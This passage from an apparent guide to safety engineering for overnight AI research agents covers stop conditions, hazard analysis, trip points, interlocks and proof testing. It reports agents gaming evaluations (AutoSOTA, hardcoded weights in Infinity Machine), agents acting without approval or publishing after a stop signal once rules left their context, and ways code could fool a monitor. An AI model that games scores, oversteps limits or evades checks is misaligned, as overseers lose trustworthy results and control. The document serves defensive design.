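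This version still has no baseline. Suppose the night began at 1.000, the best score so far is 0.980, and the latest experiment failed with 1.005. The next one scores 0.975. That is a gain of 0.025 on the starting score, 0.005 on the best score and 0.030 on the latest one, so the run stops under two of the three readings. The best score is the right comparison here because the agent was editing the version that achieved it.

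A moving baseline has the same weakness as the 2016 rule, since five gains of 0.015 would add up to 0.075 without triggering a stop. The researcher can add a second condition that limits the total gain since the start of the night.

The condition should also specify that the harness scores the model and that the first score counts, because an agent allowed to score a model several times can report whichever result keeps the run going. With the remaining parts filled in, the condition reads as follows.

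| Part | Wording in the run plan |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Bits per byte on the approved test text, before rounding |
| Measurement | Once per experiment, when training ends, with the approved scoring function; the first valid score counts |
| Baseline | The lowest score kept so far that night, or the starting score if the agent has kept no edits |
| Threshold | A drop of more than 0.02 |
| Who measures | The harness; a score reported by the agent does not count |
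| What stops | The whole run goes on hold, and the harness preserves the edit and the trained model |
| Who is told | The harness messages the researcher and the reviewer within one minute |
| Missing measurement | If a trained model has no valid score ten minutes after its experiment began, the harness acts as if the score had crossed the threshold |

People are most likely to leave out the last row. Without it, the stop condition would no longer work if the scoring program broke or an agent found a way to prevent scoring. Engineers apply the same principle in fail-safe design, where a lost signal shuts the equipment down. If NIH had attached this rule to the annual report, it would have had to pause EcoHealth's project in October 2019. Instead, it first asked for the report in July 2021.

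NIH has since moved closer to such a rule. UMBC's copy of the notice, *NIH Final Updated Policy Guidance for Subaward/Consortium*, describes a plan to require foreign partners to give the main grant holder copies of their notebooks and data at regular intervals. In the proposal, NIH warned that failure to provide requested documents could lead to enforcement. This is weaker than an automatic stop, because an official still has to notice that documents are missing and decide to act.

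The stop rule applies when a trained model exists and nobody knows its score, because the agent might build on that model. If a crash leaves no trained model, there is nothing to measure, and the agent can move on once the harness has deleted any leftover files. Stopping for every missing score would be too strict for autoresearch, where programs often crash.

False stops will still happen. A hold at 1 a.m., three hours into the run, prevents the remaining 60 experiments but leaves about $200 of computing unspent. A researcher who loses several nights to a faulty scoring program should repair the program, or let the harness retry once when the first attempt returns no score. Dropping the rule would prevent these lost nights, but the loop could then run for hours on results that nobody had measured.

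Before the run, two people can test the wording on about ten invented log entries, including awkward ones such as a drop of exactly 0.02, an unreadable score and a crash halfway through training. Each person independently marks every entry "stop" or "continue", and wherever they disagree, the wording needs rewriting. NIH and EcoHealth could have done this in 2016 with a few made-up graphs. A graph showing a tenfold gap in genome copies that closed by the end of the experiment would probably have exposed their disagreement in an afternoon.

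## Defining forbidden states and setting trip points ahead of them

A rule about implausible scores covers one possible failure in the example run. The researcher still has to find the others, and past experience helps little with a new agent on a new task. Chemical engineers had the same problem with new plants. In 1963 three people at the British company ICI spent three days a week for four months searching the design of a phenol plant for weaknesses. Their method developed into the *hazard and operability study*, or HAZOP.

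### Searching with guide words

The international standard for these studies is the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016). A team divides the system into parts and writes down what each part is supposed to do, called its *design intent*. The team then combines each property of the part, such as flow or temperature, with a fixed set of *guide words*. Here are the guide words applied to a pipe that carries cooling water.

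| Guide word | Deviation |
|---|---|
| No | No water flows |
| More | Too much water flows |
| Less | Too little water flows |
| As well as | The water also carries oil |
| Part of | The water lacks its rust inhibitor |
| Reverse | Water flows backwards |
| Other than | A different liquid flows |
| Early, late | Water starts flowing at the wrong time |
| Before, after | Water starts flowing at the wrong step, such as after heating has begun |

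The team works out the causes and consequences of each plausible deviation and skips combinations that make no sense. IEC lists software among the method's uses, and a property can be the data a program handles.

Guide words help people find hazards that nobody has seen. Someone recalling past accidents might think of a burst pipe, but the word "reverse" prompts the team to ask whether hot chemicals could run back into the water supply. However, IEC warns that the search is comprehensive only if the listed properties cover every aspect of the design intent, and that its value depends on an accurate description of the design.

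That is awkward for a research loop, in which the agent redesigns `train.py` up to 96 times a night. *ARGOS* (2026), a study of robots that follow open-ended instructions, similarly objects that most hazard analysis starts from a fixed list of functions, such as "navigate" and "lift", and that this fails when every new instruction can create new behaviour. This is a good reason not to base the hazard analysis on the agent's code. It is less of a problem for an analysis of what surrounds the code, because the test data, the budget and the network connection should stay in the same condition all night.

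### Which hazards need an automatic stop

A study like this can produce a long list of deviations, but few justify an automatic shutdown. *Layers-of-protection analysis* (LOPA), which the chemical industry developed in the 1990s, helps a team choose which ones do. The team estimates how often something will go wrong and multiplies that by each existing safeguard's probability of failure. If the result is higher than the company tolerates, the team first looks for a safer design and adds an automatic shutdown if redesign isn't enough.

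Frederickson (2002), in *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method*, reproduces a worked example from a draft international standard. A chemical reactor loses its cooling water, the pressure rises, a column ruptures and the escaping vapour catches fire. The team expects to lose cooling water once in ten years. Four protections each fail one time in ten: rules that keep sparks out of the area, a control loop that shuts off the steam heating, an alarm that prompts an operator to do the same, and restricted access to the area. A relief valve fails one time in 100. The chance of the accident in any year is therefore

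0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0000001,

or once in ten million years. This already satisfied the company, but the team added an automatic steam shut-off anyway, because the vessel had a suitable pressure sensor and the extra protection cost little.

The method is strict about which safeguards count. Each must reduce the risk at least tenfold and work independently of the others. The alarm in the example qualified only because it used a different controller from the steam loop. When the team considered a second cause, a failure of the steam loop itself, it could no longer count that loop as protection, and the estimate rose to once in a million years. (The draft's text gives once in 100,000 years at this point, but its own table and the multiplication both give a million.)

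After the 2005 fire at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, a task group suggested layers of protection analysis (LOPA) as a more consistent way to decide how reliable an automatic shutdown must be, according to *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. A later report, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, adds that a safeguard should be independent and auditable before anyone counts it as protection.

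Few of the usual safeguards on a research loop would pass these tests. An instruction telling the agent to stop at 6 a.m. is not independent protection if the agent causes the problem. A sleeping researcher also provides little protection, and the draft standard assumes that even people who are awake fail 50% to 100% of the time when acting under stress.

Suppose that one night in 50 the example loop fails to end on time, and that the laboratory will accept overspending on one night in 1,000. With no independent safeguard in place, an automatic stop may fail on at most

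(1/1,000) ÷ (1/50) = 0.05

of the occasions that need it, or one in 20. A simple timer outside the agent should manage that. The weak part of the sum is the one night in 50. Chemical companies have decades of records on pumps and valves, whereas a laboratory may have only a few weeks of experience with an agent. For now, the analysis is more useful for showing which safeguards count than for proving that a run is safe.

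### A limit and the trip point before it

Once a hazard needs an automatic stop, someone has to decide when the stop acts. The clearest legal text on this is a US nuclear rule, 10 CFR 50.36, listed in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR) as *Technical specifications* (2026). It distinguishes two numbers that people often confuse.

A nuclear reactor's *safety limit* protects a physical barrier that holds in radioactive material. If the reactor exceeds this limit, the operator must shut it down and may not restart it until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) agrees. The trip point is the setting at which automatic protection acts. The operator must choose it so that the protection "will correct the abnormal situation before a safety limit is exceeded". The safety limit therefore marks the edge of a forbidden state, and a trip point set at that limit is too late.

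A nuclear plant's safety limits come from an analysis of what the plant can withstand. If that analysis assumes a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, the NRC makes that pressure the legal limit. The NIH's one-log rule was not based on this kind of analysis.

Research loops often use one number as both the forbidden limit and the trip point. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, the harness ends a run when spending on the language model rises above its cap, so the run has already exceeded the cap when it stops. This hardly matters if the excess is the price of one model request, but it matters more if spending is reported an hour late, because the run can keep spending during that hour.

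### How far ahead to set the trip

The gap between the two numbers has to cover everything that can happen before the stop takes effect:

**trip point = limit − (fastest rate of change × total response time) − measurement error**

The response time starts when the true value changes and ends when it stops changing, so it includes any delay in the measurement.

The example run costs $40 an hour and has a $400 cap. Suppose the cloud provider's billing page runs up to 60 minutes behind, and shutting the machine down takes up to 15 minutes more. The run can spend $50 in those 75 minutes, so the trip point is $350 before allowing for measurement error. The billing page would show $350 after 9 hours and 45 minutes, when actual spending had reached $390, and the shutdown would use the remaining $10. If the page can also understate the total by as much as $8, the trip point falls to $342. A normal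 eight-hour night costs $320, so it would not reach either trip point.

The rate in the formula must be the fastest the run could reach, even if it usually goes more slowly. An agent that can rent a second identical machine can spend $80 an hour, which doubles the margin to $100 and lowers the trip point to $300. With ten machines it could spend $500 in 75 minutes, so no trip point could protect a $400 cap unless the researcher first limited the number of machines.

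The harness can also estimate spending by multiplying the hours elapsed by the hourly price, which removes the billing delay and leaves only the 15-minute shutdown to allow for. This cuts the margin to $10 and raises the trip point to $390. However, the estimate misses storage fees and any machine the harness does not track. The safest arrangement monitors both the billed cost and the estimate, and stops the run when either reaches its own trip point.

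When the limit is a minimum, the trip point should be above it. Suppose the example run shares a server with other researchers, whose programs start to fail if free disk space falls below 50 GB. The agent's programs can write 1 GB a second. The harness checks the disk every 60 seconds and needs 10 seconds to kill a program, so the disk could lose 70 GB before the writing stops. The trip point is therefore 120 GB of free space. If the server normally has only 110 GB free, that setting would stop every run as soon as it started. Checking every 10 seconds would lower the trip point to 70 GB and avoid these false stops.

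### Three ways to write a prohibition

Money and disk space are easy to measure, but many prohibitions have no obvious number to track, such as a rule that the project's data must not leave the server.

The researcher could list banned actions, such as using `curl` or `wget`, two common programs for transferring files. The list takes a minute to write, but an agent can get around it by accident, because a few lines of Python can open a connection without either program.

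A list of allowed actions is much stricter, because the harness refuses everything else. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, the agent can change the values of existing settings in one marked region of the training script, and the harness rejects any setting that isn't already there. Only a person can add a new one. This blocks even actions that nobody thought of, but it also prevents the agent from writing a new training method. An allowed list is only as strict as its broadest entry, so if it includes "edit and run `train.py`", the agent can do anything that a program on that machine can do.

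The third option is a condition on the state of the system, namely that no project data exist on any outside machine. This covers `curl`, Python and routes nobody has thought of. But the harness cannot inspect every outside machine, and the harm is done once the data reach one. A practical rule therefore has to use an earlier state that the harness can measure, such as an open connection between the agent's programs and the outside, much as a trip point is set ahead of a forbidden state.

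| Form | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Banned actions | Misses every route that is not on the list | Telling the agent what the harness will refuse, so that it wastes less time |
| Allowed actions | Blocks harmless new ideas, and one broad entry can let everything through | Network access, credentials and equipment |
| Condition on the state | Needs a reliable measurement that comes early enough | Harm that many different actions could cause |

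Most run plans will need a list of what the agent is allowed to access and a set of conditions describing states that must never occur. Some of these conditions are easier to check than others. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a hazard-analysis tool, built on language models, that produced a table of its own hazards. One entry is an analysis that failed validation, or was never validated, but is exported "as if it had passed". A program can test for that by comparing the exported files with the validation records. Another entry is that the tool "references, recalls, or infers" details from an earlier session. This describes an action inside the model, so it is hard to say what to measure. "The current analysis contains details that appear only in an earlier session" would be easier to check.

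### Rules that a monitor can check

Computer scientists call this type of rule a *safety property*. If a run breaks such a rule, a finite record of the run is enough to prove it, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. Formally, let P be the set of all infinite histories that the rule permits. P is a safety property if every infinite history outside P has a finite beginning that no history in P shares.

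"The agent's programs never open an outside connection" is a safety property because a single log entry can prove a violation. "The agent eventually deletes its temporary files" is not a safety property, because however long one waits, the agent might still delete them later. Adding a deadline makes it one, as in "No temporary files remain ten minutes after the run ends."

A *runtime monitor*, a program that checks a run while it happens, has only a finite history to work with. It reads events one at a time and stores as much as the rule requires. Suppose an agent may read private patient records and may visit a website, but must not visit a website after reading the records. The monitor only needs to store whether the agent has opened the records. Once it has, any request for a connection breaks the rule. A list of banned or allowed actions cannot express this rule because it doesn't account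 for order.

AgentSpec, a 2025 language for writing such rules, splits each rule into a triggering event, the conditions to check and the response. For the patient records, the trigger would be a request for a connection, the condition that the agent has already opened the records, and the response to refuse the request.

A monitor can check only what is recorded. If code in `train.py` replaces the scoring function in memory, a log of commands will show an ordinary training run. The monitor would have to inspect the function itself, or the harness would have to score results in a separate program that the agent's code cannot modify.

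### Steps that cannot be undone

The harness has to check irreversible actions, such as emailing patient records to a stranger or deleting the only copy of a dataset, before the agent takes them. Detecting a bad edit a second late does little harm, since git can restore the old file. To check an action in advance, the harness adds it to the history so far and refuses it if the extended history would break a rule.

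Trip points don't help here either, because the formula assumes that a value changes at a limited rate. Suppose the billing page shows $340, just under the trip point, and the agent asks to prepay for a $100 block of computing time. The run may have spent another $40 that the page does not yet show, so the purchase could take the total to $480 in one step. The harness has to add up these amounts before it approves the purchase.

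In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, the research agent develops a controller for a simulated spacecraft that must dock without entering a sphere with a 5-metre radius. The simulation advances in 10-second steps, and a burst of thrust changes the speed in one step but the position only in the next, so looking one step ahead would be useless. A filter instead predicts where each proposed thrust would put the spacecraft after two steps. If that point is inside the sphere or a small margin around it, the filter makes the smallest correction that would keep the spacecraft out.

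Even well-trained controllers entered the edge of the sphere without the filter, but the final controller, running with the filter, stayed outside in every repeat of the experiment. The researchers still call the filter "a soft assurance, not a guarantee", and they reject any controller that enters the sphere even once, however accurately it docks. The research agent can switch the filter off, but it cannot change this test. This restriction is sensible because an agent that could edit the test could pass it without a safe controller.

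Predicting what arbitrary code will do is much harder than predicting a spacecraft's path, because no equations of motion describe whatever the agent writes next. It is more realistic to block the agent's own programs from taking irreversible steps and have the harness carry out those steps on request. The agent would submit a written request for each purchase, message, publication or deletion outside the project folder, which the harness can check or pass to a person. Laboratory instruments need the same treatment, because an emergency stop can fail to interrupt an irreversible step, as it did with the sample injection. The example run needs none of these steps, so its harness can refuse them all.

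### Red lines for each task: AutoSOTA

General rules miss constraints specific to one experiment. *AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a research loop released in April. The system reproduces the result of a published AI method and then tries to beat it. In early tests, its agents raised scores by invalid means, such as altering the evaluation, more often than the researchers had expected.

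The researchers responded with seven "red lines", six of which apply to every paper. The agent must not change the metric's settings, the scoring code, the model's genuine outputs, the split between training and test data, or the data, and it must not improve the main score by badly damaging other scores. The seventh requires the agent to write down, before it starts optimising, any further constraints that make results on that particular paper comparable. For instance, if a model predicts future actions from past ones, how much of the past it can use may be part of the task.

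The agent then draws up at least ten ideas, checks each against the red lines and runs only those that pass. Ideas it invents later in the run go through a similar check. The check belongs at this stage because rejecting an idea before running it takes almost no effort.

The weakness is that the agents trying to raise the score also write the seventh rule and do the checking. They check ideas, but the violation may be in the code. "Rescale the inputs to a common range" would pass any reviewer, but careless code might calculate that range from the test data. The paper also gives the number of red lines as six, seven and eight in different places. This is harmless in an article, but in a run plan it would leave people wondering whether a rule was missing.

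AutoSOTA improved on the published method for 105 of 125 papers, taking about five hours on each. The researchers had tried 745 papers and dropped those whose software would not install or whose experiments took too long, so the success rate applies to papers with experiments that are fairly easy to run. The result shows that agents can find plenty of improvements while working under rules like these, but it is little evidence of how often they obeyed the rules, because an improvement that came from undetected cheating would count towards the 105.

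Letting the agent draft the task-specific rules is still a good idea, because it reads all of the code and may notice a constraint the researcher has forgotten. But the reviewer should approve the list before the run, and the agent should be able to add rules later but not remove any. Where possible, the researcher should also turn each rule into a state the harness can test. For example, "do not modify the evaluation script" becomes "every score in the log came from the approved script".

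### Applying the guide words to the example run

The researcher and the reviewer can study the example run in an hour or two. They need to examine six parts: the data, the evaluation code, credentials, spending, the network and the shared server. Pairing each part with the seven basic guide words and the four about time and order gives 66 combinations, many of them meaningless.

For the data, the design intent is that the model trains on the approved text and processes the test text only when the harness scores the model. "Part of" could mean a score based on an easy fraction of the test text. "As well as" could mean training text that also contains test passages. "Before" could mean a training program that reads the test text before scoring begins. This is possible in autoresearch because the training script loads the scoring function.

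"Reverse" concerns whether information flows from the test back into the training, which it does in this loop by design. The agent keeps whichever edits lower the test score, so after 96 experiments part of the best score may be luck. The researcher cannot forbid this feedback without abolishing the loop, so they have to account for it when judging the results.

The following table shows the same exercise for the other parts, using the $400 cap and the 50 GB disk limit from the earlier calculations.

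| Part | Guide word and deviation | Forbidden state | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Before: training code reads the test text early | The training program can read any of the test text | Makes the test text available only to the scoring program, after training ends |
| Data | Less: original files disappear | The only copy of a dataset has changed or gone | Gives the agent a read-only copy |
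| Evaluation code | Other than: a different function produces the score | The log contains a score that the approved function did not produce from the full test text | Scores the model in a separate program and checks that program against the approved copy each time |
| Credentials | More: a password is present although the plan allows none | The agent's programs can read a working password or key | Searches everything the agent can read before the start, and does not start if it finds one |
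| Spending | More: charges pass the cap | Total charges exceed $400 | Trips at $350 less measurement error, and checks the price of any purchase in advance |
| Network | Reverse: data go out instead of coming in | The agent's programs have an open connection beyond the server | Blocks every attempt, and puts the run on hold if one succeeds |
| Shared server | More: the agent fills the disk | Less than 50 GB is free | Trips at 120 GB free, or at 70 GB with faster checks |
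| Shared server | After: a program outlives the run | A program that the agent started is still running at 6:15 a.m. | Ends all of the run's programs at 6 a.m. |

Only spending, disk space and finishing time have trip points, because they change gradually enough for the harness to act before they reach a forbidden state. The remaining rows have no intermediate stage (a password is either readable or not), so the harness has to make those forbidden states unreachable beforehand and keep checking in case that protection fails.

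The table covers only the parts the researcher thought to list. The run's own records, for example, could be a seventh part, and applying "less" to them would suggest a missing log. A colleague who did not design the run is more likely to spot such a gap, which is a good reason to include the reviewer.

IEC recommends reviewing a study regularly to see whether the design intent or the hazards have changed. For this run, the agent's edits to `train.py` do not require a new study, because every state in the table is forbidden whatever that file contains. A new harness, a different server or an extra data source does require one, but most of these changes would cancel the run's approval anyway.

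## Enforcing the limits outside the agent and testing that they work

Every row of the guide-word table relies on the harness to act, for example by blocking a connection or killing a leftover program. That works only if the agent cannot switch the check off and the check has not broken without anyone noticing. Industrial engineers build an interlock as a separate system so that a fault in the controller cannot disable it. They also test it on a schedule, because a broken interlock looks the same as a working one until something goes wrong.

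### Why an interlock has its own parts

A chemical reactor's control system keeps the pressure steady by measuring it and adjusting the heating. The reactor's interlock has its own pressure sensor, logic and shut-off valve. If they shared a sensor and it stuck at a normal reading, the control system would keep heating the vessel and the interlock would never trip.

US nuclear rules require protection systems to be separate from control systems, which is Criterion 24 in the NRC's summary of its design criteria. Criterion 23 requires the protection system to "fail into a safe state" on disconnection or loss of energy. Engineers usually meet that requirement by choosing a safe position that needs no power. For example, a spring pushes a shut-off valve closed and the interlock supplies the power that holds it open, so a cut wire or blown fuse closes the valve just as the interlock would when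 it trips.

Many overnight watchdogs stop a run by sending a kill command, so a watchdog that crashes at midnight can't stop the run at 6 a.m. A permission that expires avoids this problem. The watchdog renews the run's permission every minute, and a small program outside the agent's sandbox shuts the machine down if five minutes pass without a renewal. If the watchdog crashes, the run ends early, which wastes part of a night but does no other harm.

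| Part | On a pressure vessel | In the example run, for the $400 cap |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A second pressure gauge | The cloud provider's billing page, not the agent's own log |
| Logic | A separate safety controller | A small program on another machine, under an account the agent cannot use |
| Actuator | A separate shut-off valve | The provider's power-off command, with a key that only the watchdog holds |

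The harness can enforce most of the other limits, since the agent has no write access to it. But the harness also runs the agent's commands and may hang when they do, so the stops for time and money should run outside it.

Full separation is not always worth the trouble. NRC guidance for research reactors and similar facilities accepts that most of them can keep the risk to the public very low without separating the protection system from other subsystems. A tier 1 run also poses little risk. It can waste a few hundred dollars, so read-only files, a blocked network and one external watchdog are probably enough. A tier 3 run that controls equipment or uses shared accounts needs much more.

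### Therac-25

The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine relied on its control software instead of hardware interlocks. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal.

The Therac-25 could treat a patient with a weak electron beam or with X-rays, which it made by firing a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. The strong beam must never reach a patient directly. On the earlier Therac-6 and Therac-20, software mainly made the machines more convenient to operate, according to Computing Cases' *System Safety*. The manufacturer replaced many of the hardware interlocks with software on the Therac-25.

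In Texas in 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The screen showed the corrected treatment, but the software had not registered the edit, and the machine fired with a mixture of the two settings. The Therac-20's software contained the same error, but its hardware circuits blocked the dangerous combination, so the error only blew fuses.

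The last accident had a different cause. Before each treatment, the program checked the position of a turntable only if a one-byte counter was not zero. Each pass through the set-up routine added one to the counter, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. An operator who pressed a button at that moment could fire the beam with the turntable in the wrong place. Weeks of normal use would have suggested that the check was working.

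*The Therac-25 Incidents* points out that the manufacturer's first safety analysis left out the software, although safety depended almost entirely on it. In 1987 the company announced a hardware circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and halts the beam after a single pulse. Leveson and Turner describe it as independent protection against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors.

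Because that circuit measures the dose, it protects against hazards nobody wrote down. It works whether an overdose comes from a fast typist, a counter or an undiscovered bug, but it can't prevent a harm that its sensor doesn't measure. Similarly, a spending cutoff stops an expensive run whatever made it expensive, but it would not stop an agent from fabricating results all night in a cheap run.

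A hardware backup may not be independent either. Looking back after 30 years in *The Therac-25*, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. Nearly everything in a research loop is software, so independence has to come from separate machines, accounts and code.

### When a rule drops out of the agent's context

An agent's instructions sit in its *context*, the text the model reads before each step. A long run fills the context, so the harness periodically replaces older text with a summary (*compaction*). *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when the summary leaves out the rules.

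The researchers ran five models through 1,800 simulated tasks in 16 kinds of work, such as restoring a cloud service or refunding a customer. Every task had a permitted way to finish. In the first 1,200 runs, they varied whether the task was urgent, whether the summary omitted the rules, and whether a forbidden action would work if the agent tried it. They counted a violation only when a forbidden action changed something in the simulated world. Each cell in this table covers 300 runs.

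| | Forbidden action unavailable | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Rules kept | 0% | 9.33% |
| Rules omitted | 0% | 55% |

Urgency mattered much less. When the rules were missing and the forbidden action was available, it raised violations from 49.3% to 60.7%.

The researchers then tried ten new kinds of urgent task, each with a forbidden action available. Without the rules, agents committed violations in 62% of 250 runs, with rates for individual models ranging from 30% to 92%. With the rules restored, they committed none in another 250. A final comparison on four of those tasks showed that compaction itself did not cause the violations. Agents whose summary included the rules committed none in 100 runs, while agents whose summary omitted them committed violations in 87% of runs.

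In one of those tasks, the agent had to prepare to return a production system to an earlier version. The summary kept the goal and mentioned that an earlier version was available, but omitted the requirement to wait for the release owner's approval. In all 25 runs, the agent changed the live system without waiting for approval.

The researchers deleted the rules on purpose, so the study does not show how often an ordinary summary loses them. The zeros in the left-hand column are true by definition, since an action that cannot work cannot do damage. This is also the reason to enforce limits outside the agent, because a blocked action stays blocked whatever the agent remembers. A rule in the context gives weaker protection even when it is present, as the 9.33% shows. Zero violations in 250 runs is still compatible with a true rate of about 1.2%, which would mean about four violations a year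 for a nightly loop.

The average also hides big differences between tasks. In one task, the agent had to stop a software release on command. Agents published after the stop signal in 22.5% of runs across all conditions, close to the 25% expected if every agent did so whenever the rule was missing and the publish command worked. In another task, agents edited an evaluation record, the forbidden action, in only 2% of runs. That is mildly reassuring for loops like autoresearch, where a summary written after 60 experiments could easily drop Karpathy's one-sentence ban on editing `prepare.py`.

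The obvious fix is to keep the rules out of the text that gets summarized. *Deep Researcher Agent* (Zhang, 2026) gives the agent a human-written brief of up to 3,000 characters, which the agent cannot change. The harness shortens only the agent's own log, to about 2,000 characters, and supplies the brief again in every cycle. In the example run, the stop conditions and forbidden states belong in that brief. The harness should still enforce them, but an agent that knows the limits will waste less time running into them.

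### Rules in the plan and rules in the code

Meiklejohn's research run shows how this can go wrong even without compaction. His agent was studying live recordings of a rock band. The written protocol reserved all 25 recordings of five songs for one final test. The agent opened 22 of them while it was still choosing its method, because the only protection was a label in a data file.

An earlier rule required separate training and test data, and the agent's report showed a clean split. But the code had split *pairs* of performances, so the same recording could appear in both a training pair and a test pair. Meiklejohn eventually abandoned both bodies of work and had the files removed, but 1,120 generated files remained in shared storage, and a later analysis loaded 131 of them. This time the effect on the results was small. He recommends keeping reserved data inaccessible until someone records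 its release, which a file permission can enforce.

Zhang's system requires the agent to run a trial of about two training steps before each real training job. Over more than 500 experiment cycles in four projects, these trials caught faults such as missing imports and arrays of the wrong size in 18% of planned experiments, and fewer than 3% of training runs crashed afterwards. A program that trained on the test data would still pass the trial, because it would run without errors.

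The same system stops its worker agents from overwriting the three files that hold the brief, the log and the state of the run. One of those workers also has shell access. If the protection covers only the agents' file-writing tool, that worker could still overwrite the files with a single shell command, so the operating system should block those writes too.

*Infinity Machine* goes further and divides the whole system in two. One part, the kernel, holds the scoring programs, the hidden test data, the budget and the records. The agent may propose changes to its own prompts and tools, which sit outside the kernel, but the kernel rejects any edit that changes even one byte of its own files. After one run cost $7.15 and pushed a $10 session to $13.88, the developer set a default cap of $4 per run, which the kernel checks before every call to the language model. Five later runs hit the cap.

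None of this stopped agents from exploiting overly generous scoring rules, which they did four times without touching the kernel. One task was to build the smallest possible model that could add ten-digit numbers. An agent turned four of the model's weights into constants in the program, which cut the official parameter count from five to one.

The kernel also enforced one rule that was backwards. An agent had written a task whose aim was to sort 31 inputs with as few comparators as possible (a comparator swaps two values if they are in the wrong order). It reversed the scoring range, so a network with 186 comparators earned the top score of 1.0, and a record-breaking network with 179 would have earned 0.364. The kernel's validation, a hostile audit and an independent recheck all missed the error. It had no consequences because no agent found a network with 179. Leveson and Turner wrote in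 1993 that most computer-related accidents came from errors in the requirements, such as omissions, rather than from coding mistakes. Enforcement doesn't protect against that kind of error. Checking that a solution known to be good scores higher than one known to be worse would have exposed this one in a minute.

Programs other than the agent can also break a run. O'Reilly published a user's account of an overnight autoresearch session in which a linter, a program that tidies code, changed a learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3 every time the agent saved `train.py`. The agent looked at git, which recorded the value it had chosen, and carried on. The session wasted about four hours of computing without crashing or raising an alert. A check has to compare the file that is about to run with the version the agent committed, instead of relying on the git record alone.

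### How often a stop may fail

In the earlier calculation, the example run's finishing timer was allowed to fail one time in 20 when needed. Engineers express such requirements as *safety integrity levels*. The general standard is IEC 61508, and IEC 61511 applies it to the process industry.

| Safety integrity level | Average chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 |
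| 2 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 |

The timer's failure rate of one in 20 puts it in level 1. Strictly, this scale applies only to protection that is needed no more than once a year. A loop that overruns one night in 50 needs its timer about seven times a year, and at that frequency the standard uses dangerous failures per hour instead. The once-a-year scale is simpler and good enough for a rough design.

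The 2010 second edition of IEC 61508 is still current. Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to the entry for the new IEC standard, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The IEC 61511 series that IEC (2026) sells contains a first part from 2016 with a 2017 amendment.

The level depends heavily on testing. A safety system sits idle until something goes wrong, so a fault can stay hidden until someone needs the system or tests it, as teaching notes from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, explain. Engineers therefore run *proof tests* at regular intervals. Call the rate of undetected failures λ and the time between tests τ. Just after a successful test, the chance that the system has failed is zero. It then climbs almost in a straight line to about λτ just before the next test.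 Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, define the average probability of failure on demand as the mean over that interval, which for a straight line is half the final value:

**average probability of failure on demand ≈ λ × τ ÷ 2**

Take a watchdog that silently fails once in 200 nights. If the researcher tests it every 30 nights, the average is

(1/200) × 30 ÷ 2 = 0.075,

so it is out of action 7.5% of the time. (The exact formula, 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ)) ÷ λτ, gives 7.1%.) That is worse than the one in 20 that the laboratory will accept. If the researcher tests it every night, the figure drops to

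(1/200) × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.0025,

or 0.25%, and the same program meets the requirement 20 times over. Nobody had to improve the watchdog. The average assumes that the need could arise at any time between tests. A finishing timer always has to act at the end of the night, when the chance of a hidden failure is nearer 0.5%, but that is still comfortable.

A test can also miss things. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, call the share of hidden faults that a test finds its *coverage*. Suppose the nightly test confirms that the watchdog is running and answers messages, which catches 90% of faults, but does not switch any machine off. It would miss an expired password for the cloud provider. If a complete test happens only once in 100 nights, the average becomes

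0.9 × 0.25% + 0.1 × 25% = 2.7%,

more than ten times the figure for a perfect nightly test. A complete test every 30 nights brings it down to about 1%. So the example run needs a quick check every evening and a real shutdown once a month.

Fail-safe design improves the result of the same calculation by reducing λ. If the expiring permission turns nine in ten of the watchdog's silent failures into immediate stops, silent failures happen once in 2,000 nights, and even monthly testing gives 0.75%. The drawback is a false stop about every 220 nights.

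These calculations assume failures that arrive at random, such as crashes and full disks, whereas design errors recur whenever the same conditions do. A watchdog that waits for the clock to read 6 a.m. will let the run last nine hours instead of eight on the night the clocks go back, every year, however often it passes its tests in between. IEC 61508 deals with such errors mainly through rules about how people design and check the system. It offers less help with AI. According to its description, the third edition clarifies the place of artificial intelligence but limits the related requirements to the hazard and risk analysis and points to outside guidance. Laboratories have no table of how reliably an AI agent obeys an instruction to stop, so the safest assumption is zero reliability.

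### Shared causes of failure and voting

Running several watchdogs helps less than it seems to. In *two-out-of-three voting*, three sensors or watchdogs monitor the same quantity and the system stops when at least two signal a stop, so one faulty unit can't prevent a stop or cause a false one. If each unit independently raises a false alarm on 1% of nights, a single unit causes false stops at that rate, and a pair in which either unit can stop the run causes them on about 2% of nights. Two-out-of-three voting reduces this to about 0.03%.

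With nightly tests, three independent watchdogs would fail to stop the run only (λτ)² of the time, or 0.0025%. But if one failure in ten has a cause that disables all three at once, those shared failures add 0.1 × 0.25% = 0.025%, ten times as much as independent failures do. A fourth watchdog of the same kind would make almost no difference, because the shared cause would disable it too.

Safeguards in research loops often share causes of failure. Three watchdogs may use the same cloud account, so they all lose access when its password expires. If they run the same code, a bug in handling daylight saving time will make all three an hour late. Three AI models that review the agent's actions also don't give independent judgments if they learned from similar data and received the same misleading log.

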